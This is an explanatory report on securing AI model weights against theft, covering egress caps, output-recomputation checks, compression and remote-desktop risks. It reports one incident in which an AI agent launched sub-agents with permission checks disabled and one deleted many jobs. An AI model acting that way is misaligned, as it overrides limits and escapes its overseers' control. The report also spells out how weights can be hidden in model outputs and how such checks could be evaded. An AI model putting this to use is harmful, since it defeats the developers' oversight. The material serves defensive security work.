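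In *ShamAN-Q*, Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 0.6 billion weights to about 0.8 bits per weight. The largest model they tested had 14 billion weights. This is still far from compressing a frontier model to 0.1 bits per weight.

All these factors count from an original with 16 bits per weight, and not every developer stores its models that way. Kimi K3 is already down to 4 bits, so reducing it to 1.15 would make the file only about 3.5 times smaller. A terabyte of 4-bit weights would then need about 32 hours over one 20-megabit session, not 7. (The thief doesn't lose by this overall, since the same model at 16 bits would have been four times as large to begin with.)

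A developer could try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens with a penalty for regular patterns among its weights, which made the weights 3% to 10% harder to compress. That would add at most about 40 minutes to a 7-hour theft.

Sixteen-fold compression seems a reasonable pessimistic assumption for a 16-bit model, and 3- or 4-fold for a 4-bit one. In either case, it is too optimistic to rely on a defence that works only if the thief can't compress the file at all. Brown and colleagues' model leaves out the computing time that compression takes on the hacked machine, which the defenders might notice.

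### Why a screen carries more than text

Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user of a text-only AI service receives ten pages a day, which is 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes. A remote desktop running for eight hours at 5 megabits a second, the rate Microsoft recommends for a high-definition screen, receives 18 gigabytes, as much as 600,000 of those text users receive in a day. Work that changes the screen less uses less data, but eight hours of editing in Word still comes to about 450 megabytes, as much as 15,000 text users receive.

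In Brown and colleagues' main example, the time needed to steal a model depends heavily on the medium. The model has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes in all. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and a tenth of the data those accounts receive can carry weights. If the accounts receive only text, extracting the uncompressed model takes 16 years. Adding one image per account per day cuts this to 118 days, and adding half an hour of audio cuts it to 6 days. With half an hour of video as well, it takes less than four hours.

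The video in that example is high-definition, at 30 frames and 5 megabits a second. A remote desktop can send similar video for a whole working day.

Compression made the text case feasible in their model. They assumed 32-fold compression, which cuts the theft from 16 years to 188 days and, at their low detection rate, raises the chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. But that leaves half a bit per weight, slightly beyond the setting at which Qwen2-1.5B lost 8 points. For a full desktop, the theft is feasible even without compression.

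Legitimate text can also be made much smaller. In Roy Rinberg's post *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), a language model compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their size without losing a character, and to 9% after specialised training. A service that sends only text could therefore use an even slower connection. Remote desktop software already compresses its images heavily, so further compression would save much less.

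Each user receives little text, but the total across all users is large. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte, so the total traffic could carry one model a day. A commenter used published token counts to estimate 1 to 10 terabytes of text per data centre per day and models of 1 to 10 terabytes, which leaves the ratio about the same. Another commenter suggested that people would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed, so a thief can't use the full capacity of a busy text service for long.

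That protection is weaker for desktops. If the thief is the desktop's own user, nobody else is waiting for the picture or will complain that it looks wrong. But an attacker would find it much harder to collect a hundred staff desktops than a hundred chatbot accounts, because each staff desktop belongs to a known employee, while almost anyone can open accounts with a public service.

Limiting each session's data rate therefore isn't enough. Suppose a company limits each of its 1,000 staff desktops to 5 megabits a second. One hijacked desktop would need 18.5 days to send a terabyte, which gives the defenders a fair chance to catch it. All 1,000 together could send it in 27 minutes. An attacker is unlikely to take over 1,000 employees' accounts one by one, but could control all the desktops at once by breaking into the servers that host them.

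A limit on the total is better, but it has to leave room for normal work. If those 1,000 employees did nothing but edit text for eight hours, their screens would still receive about 450 gigabytes. A thief who could use that whole allowance would have the terabyte in a little over two working days.

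## Limiting and checking what leaves the server

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. It works even if the defender doesn't know how the attacker got in or where the stolen data is hidden, because 10 gigabytes of outgoing traffic can't carry more than 10 gigabytes of data. The answers people want from a model are tiny compared with its weights, so Greenblatt proposed in 2024 setting the limit close to what customers need and compressing the model's outputs to allow an even lower limit.

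Suppose a company wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least a year. The limit on everything that leaves the protected system is then

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 254 kilobits a second.

If the thief can first compress the file to a sixteenth of its size, the limit has to fall to about 16 kilobits a second. That still allows 171 megabytes a day, as much plain text as about 5,700 average chatbot users receive. This is plenty for a research team that reads a model's answers, but far too little for a public service with 100 million users.

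### Limits in use at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described "preliminary" egress limits, which restrict outgoing data, around the systems that hold the company's model weights. The limits were among more than 100 new security controls that Anthropic introduced around the release of Claude Opus 4. Many of the others followed established practice, but Anthropic called this one experimental. The first benefit came from the work of setting the limits, because staff had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also made suspicious traffic easier to spot. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed. It also saw the limits as preparation for moving the weights to air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

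Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed only that the limits make theft slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives the permitted rate. Both also exclude two kinds of attacker from the protections' scope: state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, and "sophisticated insiders". The second group includes anyone with standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A researcher whose remote desktop runs close to the weights fits that definition, so Anthropic does not claim that its limits would stop that researcher.

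According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), the hacking ability of AI models drove more of the changes in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including its appendix on weight security, than any other factor. Better hacking tools make break-ins more likely, which strengthens the case for a defence that still works after an attacker gets in.

### Software limits and hardware caps

Anthropic describes its limits as network-level restrictions. Much of their value is that an unusual flow of data raises an alarm and the security system blocks it. This fails if nobody notices the flow. It can also fail if the attacker takes over whatever enforces the limit, because someone with administrator rights can change a limit set in software.

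*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes a cap that doesn't depend on detecting a theft. The weights would sit in an isolated network inside a single building, and hardware would limit how fast data can leave it. Even a thief who went unnoticed for months could not exceed that rate. The company would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft doesn't set the rate, which would depend on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects.

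The cap relies on an assumption. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where it isn't. To keep outputs small, they suggest that a company could put the systems that need the most data inside the boundary, remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or send totals instead of raw results. The protected model could also send out only a plan, which a less capable model outside would carry out.

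The condition is reasonable for its main intended case, a company whose best models do AI research internally, but much less reasonable for remote desktops. One researcher's ordinary high-definition screen traffic, at 18 gigabytes a day, adds up to a terabyte in 56 working days. A thousand such desktops would receive 18 terabytes a day. The one-year cap of 254 kilobits a second is enough for about two people editing in Word, and the 16-kilobit cap is too low for even one.

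It helps to move the bandwidth limit from the user's connection to a link behind the desktop. Brown and colleagues suggest this for services that produce speech or images, with the language model on its own servers, separate machines making the media, and a tight limit on the link between them. A company could similarly run its desktops on a machine that doesn't hold the weights but sends questions to the model and receives text back. The user's screen could then use any amount of bandwidth, because a thief who took over the desktop would still have to pull the weights through the limited link to the model. This works for staff who only need the model's answers. Programs that read the weights directly have to run inside the boundary, and a live image of their display has to be sent out.

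### Recomputing a model's answers

A cap on outgoing data limits legitimate and stolen data alike. In their 2025 paper on verification, Rinberg and colleagues add a check on whether the model could have written the outgoing text. Like Brown and colleagues, they assume that an attacker controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers.

The check works because a model's random choices can be reproduced. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random using a formula that starts with a number called the seed. Rerunning the same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore give the same text. A thief who hides data in the text has to change some of the tokens, so it no longer matches what a rerun produces.

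The system works as follows:

1. The server that handles customers' requests logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these answers at random, in a way the attacker can't predict.
3. It runs each prompt and answer through a clean copy of the model. Since it already has the full answer, it can compute the probabilities for every position in one pass, at least three times faster than generating the text again.
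4. It repeats the random draw at each position, using the logged seed, and scores how likely an honest server would have been to choose the token that was sent.
5. If the scores are too low, the security team investigates. A stricter version holds each answer back until it passes.

The server needs scores because reruns don't always match exactly, even when no one has tampered with the output. Computers round numbers, and a busy graphics processor may add them in a different order, which changes the result slightly. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times, and the answers diverged at about 5% of points. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on hardware they controlled, the answers diverged at only 0.2% of points.

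In the sampling method tested, the software adds a random number, fixed by the seed, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier reproduces those random numbers and estimates the chance that a small rounding error could have given the sent token the highest total. Rounding could plausibly explain a token whose total is slightly below the highest, but a much lower total is suspicious.

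This also limits how much data a careful thief can hide. To avoid being flagged, the thief must choose among the tokens the verifier would accept. If there are *k* of them, the choice carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a position with only one acceptable token carries none. Rinberg and colleagues observed roughly 98% of positions with one acceptable token and 2% with two. At those rates, the thief can hide an average of at most 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits for a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

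The measured bound is looser, partly because the score is imperfect. For the largest model tested, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check, based on how highly the model ranked the token. The verifier marks a badly scoring token as suspicious if it is among the model's top eight choices, and as dangerous if it ranks lower. The bound counts each suspicious token as 3 bits (log₂ 8).

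The tests used four open models with between 3 and 30 billion weights, 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an undetected thief could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity to carry data, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long. The check worked slightly less well with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

The paper's abstract puts the false positive rate below 10⁻², or 1% of honest tokens, but its introduction puts it at 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. For 500-token answers, a 1% rate would mean five false alarms per answer on average, while a 0.01% rate would mean one every twenty answers. The plots give the rate in percent, so 0.01% is probably right.

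The other problem is the unit in the main example, a one-terabyte model with "1000Gb" of traffic a day. According to the paper, the check would extend the theft from about one day to more than 200. But "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 gigabytes. At that rate the theft would take eight days without the check and over four years with it. The one-day figure fits only if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes, and the paper uses a terabyte a day elsewhere, so "Gb" is almost certainly a mistake for "GB".

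A service that sends out a terabyte a day, at 2 kilobytes per answer, sends 500 million answers. Checking a small random sample can be enough to find stolen data. If 1% of answers carry it, a sample of 460 will include at least one such answer 99% of the time.

The 200-fold slowdown applies only to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. One who doesn't mind being detected can still send data at full speed, and may finish before anyone reads the alarm unless the system holds answers back or a cap slows the transfer. The scheme also fails if the attacker can alter the logs, take over the verifier or send data some other way, such as through the timing of answers. It fails too if the attacker controls the seeds, because they could try many seeds and send only correctly generated answers that happen to encode the stolen data, all of which would pass the check.

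### Checking a desktop session

Rinberg and colleagues studied only text that a model writes. Judging from how their method works, it probably wouldn't carry over well to a remote desktop. A model's answer depends on the weights, the prompt, the seed and a few settings, all of which a verifier can store, but the picture on a researcher's screen depends on every key press and its timing, the files on the machine, the other programs running, and whatever arrived over the network. A company could try to record all of this and replay the session on a second machine, but that would be expensive.

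Even a perfect replay could miss the theft, because the user of a desktop chooses which programs to run, whereas the defender of a chatbot knows which program should have produced the output. If a researcher runs a script that displays the weights as a grid of coloured squares, the second machine will run the same script and display the same squares. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their scheme, which does not protect the weights if revealing them is the model's intended behaviour.

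Recomputation might still prevent a narrower trick, in which a hacked machine hides data in the way it compresses the video. A trusted machine could take the uncompressed picture and compress it instead, but any data hidden in the picture itself would remain.

The check on text is still useful if the desktop and the model run on separate machines. The model's machine then sends the desktop only answers from a known program, and the company can verify them before they reach the desktop, which is the less predictable part of the system.

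### Sending fewer bits per answer

The less data honest users need, the lower the cap can be. Language models can compress text well because they are good at predicting it. The sender uses a small model to predict each token and gives likely tokens shorter codes than unlikely ones. The receiver runs the same model to decode them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a specially trained version that shrinks chatbot text to 9% of its size. At that ratio, the 16-kilobit cap could serve more than 60,000 average text users, up from 5,700.

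The same researchers compressed text further by not preserving the exact wording. They asked a model to restate its solution as briefly as possible, then compressed the restatement. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced the text to 3.9% of its original size, compared with 7.3% for compression alone. The user receives only the shorter version, which may matter if the longer explanation was useful. The sender and receiver also have to compute identical predictions, so the rounding differences that complicate verification could make a compressed message unreadable.

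Their most extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. A weaker model tries to solve a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. A stronger model answers them, and the weaker one uses the answers to revise its work. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the protected side can run its own copy of the weaker model and generate the same questions. Only the ten answers leave, at one bit each. Sending out a terabyte this way would take 800 billion exchanges.

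Rinberg and colleagues suggest a layered design based on this. The strongest model would have the strictest output cap and send only yes-or-no answers, while a weaker model outside that cap would write the full replies. This makes sense if theft of the stronger model would be much more dangerous. If theft of either model would be too dangerous, the weaker one also needs a strict cap, and most of the advantage disappears.

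They tested the method with two Anthropic models, the weaker Claude Haiku and the stronger Claude Opus. The table gives the share of problems that Haiku solved after the ten questions, counting only those that Opus could solve and Haiku at first couldn't. In the comparison column, Haiku answered its own questions, so it got no information from Opus.

| Test | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers |
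|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

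According to the paper's abstract, ten questions recover 23% to 72% of the gap between the models on standard tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But the 72% comes from only twelve problems, and Haiku recovered 67% of those by itself. Opus's answers added at most nine points, in geometry, and nothing on three of the tests. Most of the improvement seems to come from making Haiku check its own work, which it can do without Opus.

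The test also favored the method, because Opus had the correct solution while it answered. In real use, Opus would have to rely on its own solution, which might be wrong. Haiku did better on some hard tests when Opus also wrote the questions, reaching 51.5% on the programming test. But Haiku can't reproduce Opus's questions, so they would have to cross the boundary too, which would take far more than ten bits.

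The idea is promising for questions with short, checkable answers, but these results don't show that ten bits can replace access to a strong model. Lossless compression is the safer choice for now. It allows a cap about eleven times lower without changing the text the user gets.

### Changing and marking the weights

If a theft is slow, the defender can change the weights before the thief has all of them. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers, and in 2023 Shlegeris suggested switching between such sets at intervals so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. Brown and colleagues examined a version of this defence and found a way around part of it. They used a standard matrix calculation to put the pieces into a common form, and for one layer of a 1.5-billion-weight model they recovered useful weights with only tens of training steps. Recovering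 the whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may still increase the time and computing power a thief needs.

They were more optimistic about forensic watermarks, which help the owner identify a model after someone has stolen it. The owner encodes a 128-bit message by making small changes to randomly chosen weights. The message can record the time and the server the copy came from, so investigators could use a recovered copy to find where the leak happened and support a legal claim. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a data-centre chip.

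The mark must survive further training, because a thief will probably retrain the model. Brown and colleagues placed it where training on ordinary text should disturb it least, and added an error-correcting code. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the whole message.

They didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose. The fine-tuning was also light compared with the recovery training in their compression experiments, which used up to 800 times as many tokens. Compression that discards most of the detail in the weights might erase small changes too. The owner also needs the stolen weights to read the mark, and is unlikely to get them if the thief runs the model privately and never shares the file.

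## When the user's device is untrusted or compromised

Whoever controls the client can see everything the user sees and do everything the user is allowed to do. No remote desktop product can prevent this, because the client has to decrypt the picture to show it, and the hosted machine has to act on the key presses it receives. Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but a program on the client can read the picture once it is decrypted.

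Malware that has taken over a researcher's client can record keystrokes and the screen, including any code, results or private messages the researcher opens. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* warns that a keystroke logger can capture administrators' passwords even when the attacker cannot extract stored ones. The malware can also copy the session token, so that the attacker can connect from another computer, or type commands into the open session while the researcher is away. The hosted machine will carry out those commands as the researcher's own.

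How much a hacked client exposes depends mostly on what the researcher's account is allowed to do. If the account can't open the weights, an attacker using it needs another flaw to read them, either in the permissions or in the hosted machine itself. But files the researcher could open but never has are as exposed as the one on the screen.

### The same malware on three devices

In a hypothetical attack, a researcher opens a malicious attachment that gives the attacker full control of the device. The model is the usual one-terabyte example, and the company has turned off clipboard and drive sharing.

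| What the attacker can do | Laptop holding the weights | Client with a full desktop near the weights | Client that can only submit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Yes, in 22 hours at 100 megabits/s | Yes, in 4.6 days at 20 megabits/s | No |
| Read code and notes | Whatever is on the laptop | Whatever the account can open | Only what is in the conversations |
| Run programs beside the original weights | No | Yes | No |
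| Use the model | Indefinitely, on the attacker's own chips | Until the company closes the account | Until the company closes the account |

If the file is on the laptop, it leaves through the researcher's home broadband, where the company's egress limits don't apply. Software on the laptop might notice a 22-hour upload, but if it doesn't, the company has no other chance to catch it.

A client device connected to a full remote desktop has no weight file to copy, so an attacker who controls the device has to work through the session. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends turning off drive sharing on the server, where a hacked client can't turn it back on.

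With the side features off, an attacker can extract the weights only as screen images, and the company can cap or interrupt the transfer. The attacker's commands are harder to contain because they need almost no bandwidth. In a few seconds, the attacker could alter training code or leave a program running on the hosted machine, and wiping the client would not remove it.

The prompt-only account is much safer for the weights, because the company chooses the program that answers. Even if the attacker had also hacked the server and could fill every answer with stolen data, a single conversation at 100 tokens a second carries only about 400 bytes a second, so copying the terabyte would take 79 years. The attacker can still read old conversations and collect the model's answers, which are themselves valuable.

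Moving the desktop into the data centre gives the company more time and a place to intervene. Limiting what the account can do helps more because it removes the direct route to the weights.

### Why a strong login doesn't protect an open session

A hardware security key is a small device that the user plugs in or taps when logging in. It signs a one-time message from the website, and the signature works only for that site's address. A signature collected by a fake login page therefore won't work on the real site, which makes these keys a very good defence against phishing.

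However, the login proves only that the right person was there when the session began. After that, the server accepts the session token or the open connection as proof. *Security architecture anti-patterns*, a 2019 paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem to online banking, where malware on a customer's computer takes over the session after the customer has logged in with two factors. According to the paper, malware can do the same to a remote desktop.

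The company could require another tap of the security key before each sensitive action, such as copying a weight file, which would help against an attacker working while the researcher is away. But most keys have no screen, so the researcher relies on the client to show what a tap will approve, and a hacked client can show one request while submitting another. Researchers also wouldn't tolerate having to tap for every command.

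### Working from a less trusted device

NCSC uses the term "browse-up" for administering a system from a device that is less trusted than the system. Companies often try to make this safe with a jump box, a protected server that administrators have to pass through. NCSC calls the idea that this adds trust a common misconception. A jump box is useful for recording what administrators do, and it lets the company expose only one protocol to the outside, but it can't establish that the person giving the commands is an authorized administrator.

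A hosted desktop near the weights has the same weakness. It accepts commands from whoever controls the client, even if its operators patch it daily and monitor it closely.

By NCSC's test, any device used to browse the web or read outside email is untrusted, which covers nearly every office laptop. *Privileged Access Workstations* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, also says that standard company devices are unsuitable for administrative work. Even a hardened one has to run many applications for ordinary business, and each gives attackers another way in. ETSI wants highly trusted systems to be completely inaccessible from less trusted devices, and it names remote desktop as one of the services that can let attackers in. ETSI wrote the specification with telecoms companies in mind but intends its principles for any industry. NCSC's paper is still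 at version 1.0, though in March 2025 the centre also published principles for the dedicated workstations that administrators should use, which ETSI cites.

Both documents are about administrators, and a researcher who only reads a model's answers isn't one. But a researcher who can run programs beside the weights has similar power over the weights, so the warning should apply to them too. It applies less to a customer renting GPUs, because hacking that customer's laptop mainly endangers the customer's own data and budget.

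The recommended alternative is "browse-down", in which the sensitive work happens on a clean device that never opens web pages or outside email itself. When the user needs the web, the clean device displays a separate, less trusted machine. NCSC suggests a remote desktop as one way to do this. If a malicious page takes over the browsing machine, the attacker still has to break into the clean device from there.

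Cale's laptop falls between the two. Its browser and email run on the hosted machine, so the laptop is exposed to less than an ordinary one. But if the researcher uses the same hosted desktop for email and for work on the weights, the malicious attachment opens beside the weights, which is worse than opening it on the laptop. Separate hosted desktops for the web and for sensitive work would mostly fix this, as long as their only connection is that the same client can display both. Helm-Burger's cheaper version, in which the researcher edits files remotely and browses the web locally, is browse-up.

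US guidance is broader and less strict. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and BYOD Security* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) covers ordinary work from home, including on employees' own computers and phones ("bring your own device", or BYOD). It recommends securing every component of a remote access system against the threats the organisation expects. Those components include thin clients, so a thin client that replaces a laptop still needs protection. The 2016 revision is still the latest final version, and NIST, the US standards institute, lists a draft of the next.

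NIST (2020) summarised the guide in a bulletin that March. Its recommendations include multi-factor login and tiered remote access, according to Security Magazine's *NIST cybersecurity recommendations for working from home*. An AI company with such tiers might let a managed thin client open a research desktop, an ordinary company laptop open only office software, and a personal phone open only a calendar.

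Personal devices are hard to justify for work close to the model weights. Even when a remote desktop keeps files off a personal laptop, malware on the laptop can capture what the user sees in the session. UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds security warning over use of BYOD* quotes an NCSC researcher, Luna R, who tells organisations that have given personal devices administrator access to "revoke that access immediately".

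### Making the client harder to take over

A locked-down client gives malware fewer ways in. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* describes a workstation with restricted administrator rights and only the programs needed for the sensitive job. The workstation blocks email and web browsing, the most common routes for phishing. Its users need a second account and a second machine for everything else, which Microsoft admits is inconvenient but considers necessary.

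Few organisations will want to give everyone a dedicated workstation. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions sorts privileged staff into four tiers by how much damage their accounts could do, and its *Privileged users security policy* requires dedicated workstations only for the top two. An AI company could reserve them for people who can read the weights or change the systems that guard them. A locked-down client still has to process network traffic and decode images, and a flaw in the code that does either could let an attacker in. If the client keeps nothing on disk, a restart may remove the malware, but the attacker will still have any tokens or passwords they have already copied.

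Attestation can help the company check whether a client is still in its approved state. A security chip in the device records which software has started and signs the record, and the gateway rejects any device whose record doesn't match the approved state. techUK (2021), a British technology trade association, pointed out that the checks in ordinary operating systems leave out much of the software that actually runs, including third-party drivers and applications. An attacker who compromises one of those may go unnoticed. CloudClient, a research project started by NCSC, extended the checks to all the software and firmware on a device.

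Complete attestation is easier on a thin client, which runs a handful of programs, than on a researcher's laptop, which runs hundreds. But it proves only that the approved programs are running. If one of them has a flaw, an attacker may be able to take control of it after the check without changing the measured file.

Anthropic also lets only programs on a pre-approved list run on employees' devices, which can block malware however it arrived. The attacker then has to exploit or misuse an approved program, such as the browser. These lists are awkward for AI researchers, who write and run new programs all day, and a company may have to loosen the list for them. If the new programs run on a hosted machine instead, the list on the employee's device can stay short. This is one of the better security arguments for Cale's laptop, although Cale didn't mention it.

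### Making a stolen login less useful

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes ten controls, including the approved-software list and the egress limit. Several of the others deal with stolen logins. The company requires hardware security keys, and only approved devices that it manages can log in to systems containing weights. These two checks would stop a thief who used a researcher's password on the thief's own computer, but malware on the researcher's approved computer can wait for the researcher to log in.

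Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved network locations, to make a stolen token useless on the attacker's own machines. This should work well against someone who only copies a token, but an attacker who still controls the client can send requests from it, and it is in an approved location.

Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. At 20 megabits a second, a thief with one stolen token could send 9 gigabytes in that hour, less than 1% of the one-terabyte model file. Malware that stays on the client can continue after each new login, and would need about 111 hours of session time, or 14 eight-hour working days, to send the whole file. Frequent logins mean this theft works only while the researcher keeps logging in, but they don't stop it.

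A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights. This is the strongest of these controls against a single hacked client, because the attacker can't approve their own request. But it doesn't protect access that has already been approved. If a researcher has permission to read the weights for a week of experiments, malware on their device can use that permission during the same week. The attacker could also send a plausible request in the researcher's name, which a busy colleague might approve. Approving one job on one set of files would be safer than approving a person for a week, but Anthropic redacted some of the details, so outsiders can't tell how narrow its approvals are.

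The remaining controls work further inside the company's systems. Technical restrictions prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, so a hijacked session can't just send them to the attacker's cloud account. Barriers between networks make it harder to move from less sensitive systems to more sensitive ones, and central monitoring looks for unusual activity. Together, the ten controls push an attacker towards using the researcher's own device, during a session the researcher has opened, for things the researcher may already do. This restricts the attacker much more than if they had a password that worked from anywhere. But such an attacker is also the hardest to detect through monitoring, because their activity can look like normal work.

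The February report lists compromised user devices first among six categories of attack. The protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. Besides the targeted state attacks and sophisticated insiders mentioned earlier, Anthropic excludes around ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new kinds of attack. These exclusions depend on who the attacker is. A criminal gang that hacks the client of a researcher with standing access to systems that process the weights is in scope, even though it gets much the same access as the researcher, who is out of scope as a thief. Anthropic's claim to stop the gang therefore depends heavily on keeping it off the client or noticing it quickly.

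Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* on rud.is (2026) reports that the ten controls had not changed and that sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new methods were still out of scope. Anthropic said no frontier developer could currently stop those attackers. It also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so the public list probably makes the protections look more complete than they are.

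According to the newer report, the problem was likely to get harder because the company was adding computing power from providers whose security varied, and models were improving faster than defences. The company was also closing off other ways to misuse its models, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

One incident in the report involved no malware but shows how easily activity under an employee's access can go unnoticed. As rud.is recounts, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents covered none of this. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone, and someone quietly copying files would not have left such an obvious sign. Anthropic believes the agent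 meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks.

### Secrets small enough to photograph

Slow transfers don't protect short secrets, such as a few lines of training code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier study to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It drew on 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal such insights. One of the six new ways is shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person.

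Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that insights lack a natural "size defense", meaning that their size doesn't protect them from leaking.

Even a large codebase is small compared with a model. One cited example is a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. If it has 20,000 lines of 40 characters each, it takes up 800 kilobytes. At the strict egress limit of 254 kilobits a second, a terabyte would take a year to send, but this code would take 25 seconds. Someone could also film all of it on a phone in under seven minutes by scrolling through one 50-line screen a second.

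Doing the same with the weights would be hopeless. If each screen showed 5,000 characters, with two characters for each byte, the terabyte would fill 400 million screens, and filming them at the same speed would take nearly 13 years. (A program that displayed dense coloured patterns would be faster, up to the limits of the camera and the connection.)

The code may also be worth more than the weights in the long run, because a better training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the thief needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method. A well-funded competitor has all of these, and a small criminal group that lacks them could sell the code.

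From the third of five security levels upwards, their recommendations for work on sensitive insights include limits on the clipboard, printing and screenshots, and a ban on personal devices even where a remote desktop would technically allow them. Blocking screenshots works if the client's software enforces the block, but malware with full control of the client may get around it, and the block can't stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone.

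Looking at screens is an effective way to steal information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes. The experiment is ten years old, and "sensitive information" is easier to collect than a training method, but the result suggests that people in offices rarely challenge a stranger who is looking at their screens. People working at home encounter fewer strangers but have no security staff nearby.

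A visible watermark can discourage an employee from photographing the screen. The hosted machine draws the user's name or a session number faintly across the whole desktop, so a leaked photograph shows whose session it came from. The company can trace the leak only if it obtains the photograph, and the thief can crop or blur the mark, or avoid it entirely by retyping the code. If malware took the picture, the watermark identifies the employee whose device was hacked, and an investigator who relied on it would accuse the wrong person.

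Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend watermarks for documents, and at the fourth level they add "canary traps", which are deliberately false details. If each reader's copy contains a slightly different false detail, that detail can identify the source of a leak even after someone has retyped the document. This is harder with code, because a false detail could break the program.

An employee can pass on an idea without taking a photograph. RAND's experts were most worried about human sources, including staff who talk too freely at conferences and former employees who take what they know to a competitor. As the main protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing research into compartments so that each person sees only the parts their work requires. A remote desktop can enforce some of those divisions by controlling which files each account can open.

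The higher levels restrict where people work. At the fourth level, employees may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations, and secure research areas have privacy screens and allow no outside devices. At the fifth, nobody may work remotely on the most sensitive insights. That rules out using a remote desktop from home for this work, although using one from a guarded room without phones could still be allowed. Some of the experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that the most advanced physical protections, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the cost, but most of those with an intelligence background thought a company couldn't keep out state spies without them.

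## When the gateway or the hosting machine is attacked

An attacker who hacks the gateway may get every researcher's access, not just the access of the one researcher whose client was hacked. Hosted desktops take a company's secrets off hundreds of laptops and put them behind a few shared systems, so a flaw in any of those systems matters much more.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides an AI data centre into computing, storage, management and access zones. The access zone checks the identity of users and administrators and provides command lines, web portals and file transfer. According to the draft, this zone has a much bigger role than it does in a scientific supercomputer. Each extra job adds code that outsiders may be able to attack.

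### The gateway

A gateway has to accept connections from strangers, because users can't prove they are employees until they log in. If the code that runs before the login has a flaw, anyone on the internet can try to exploit it.

Many organisations use Citrix's NetScaler as their gateway. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026), an alert from 26 March, describes a flaw that let attackers read parts of the gateway's memory without logging in, because the gateway did not properly check some incoming data. That memory could include passwords and session tokens. TechRadar's *Critical Citrix NetScaler flaw gets official patch warning from CISA* reports that attacks began the next day, when about 30,000 NetScaler systems were reachable from the internet. Only those with a particular login configuration were vulnerable. CISA, the US cyber security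 agency, gave federal agencies until 2 April to install Citrix's fix.

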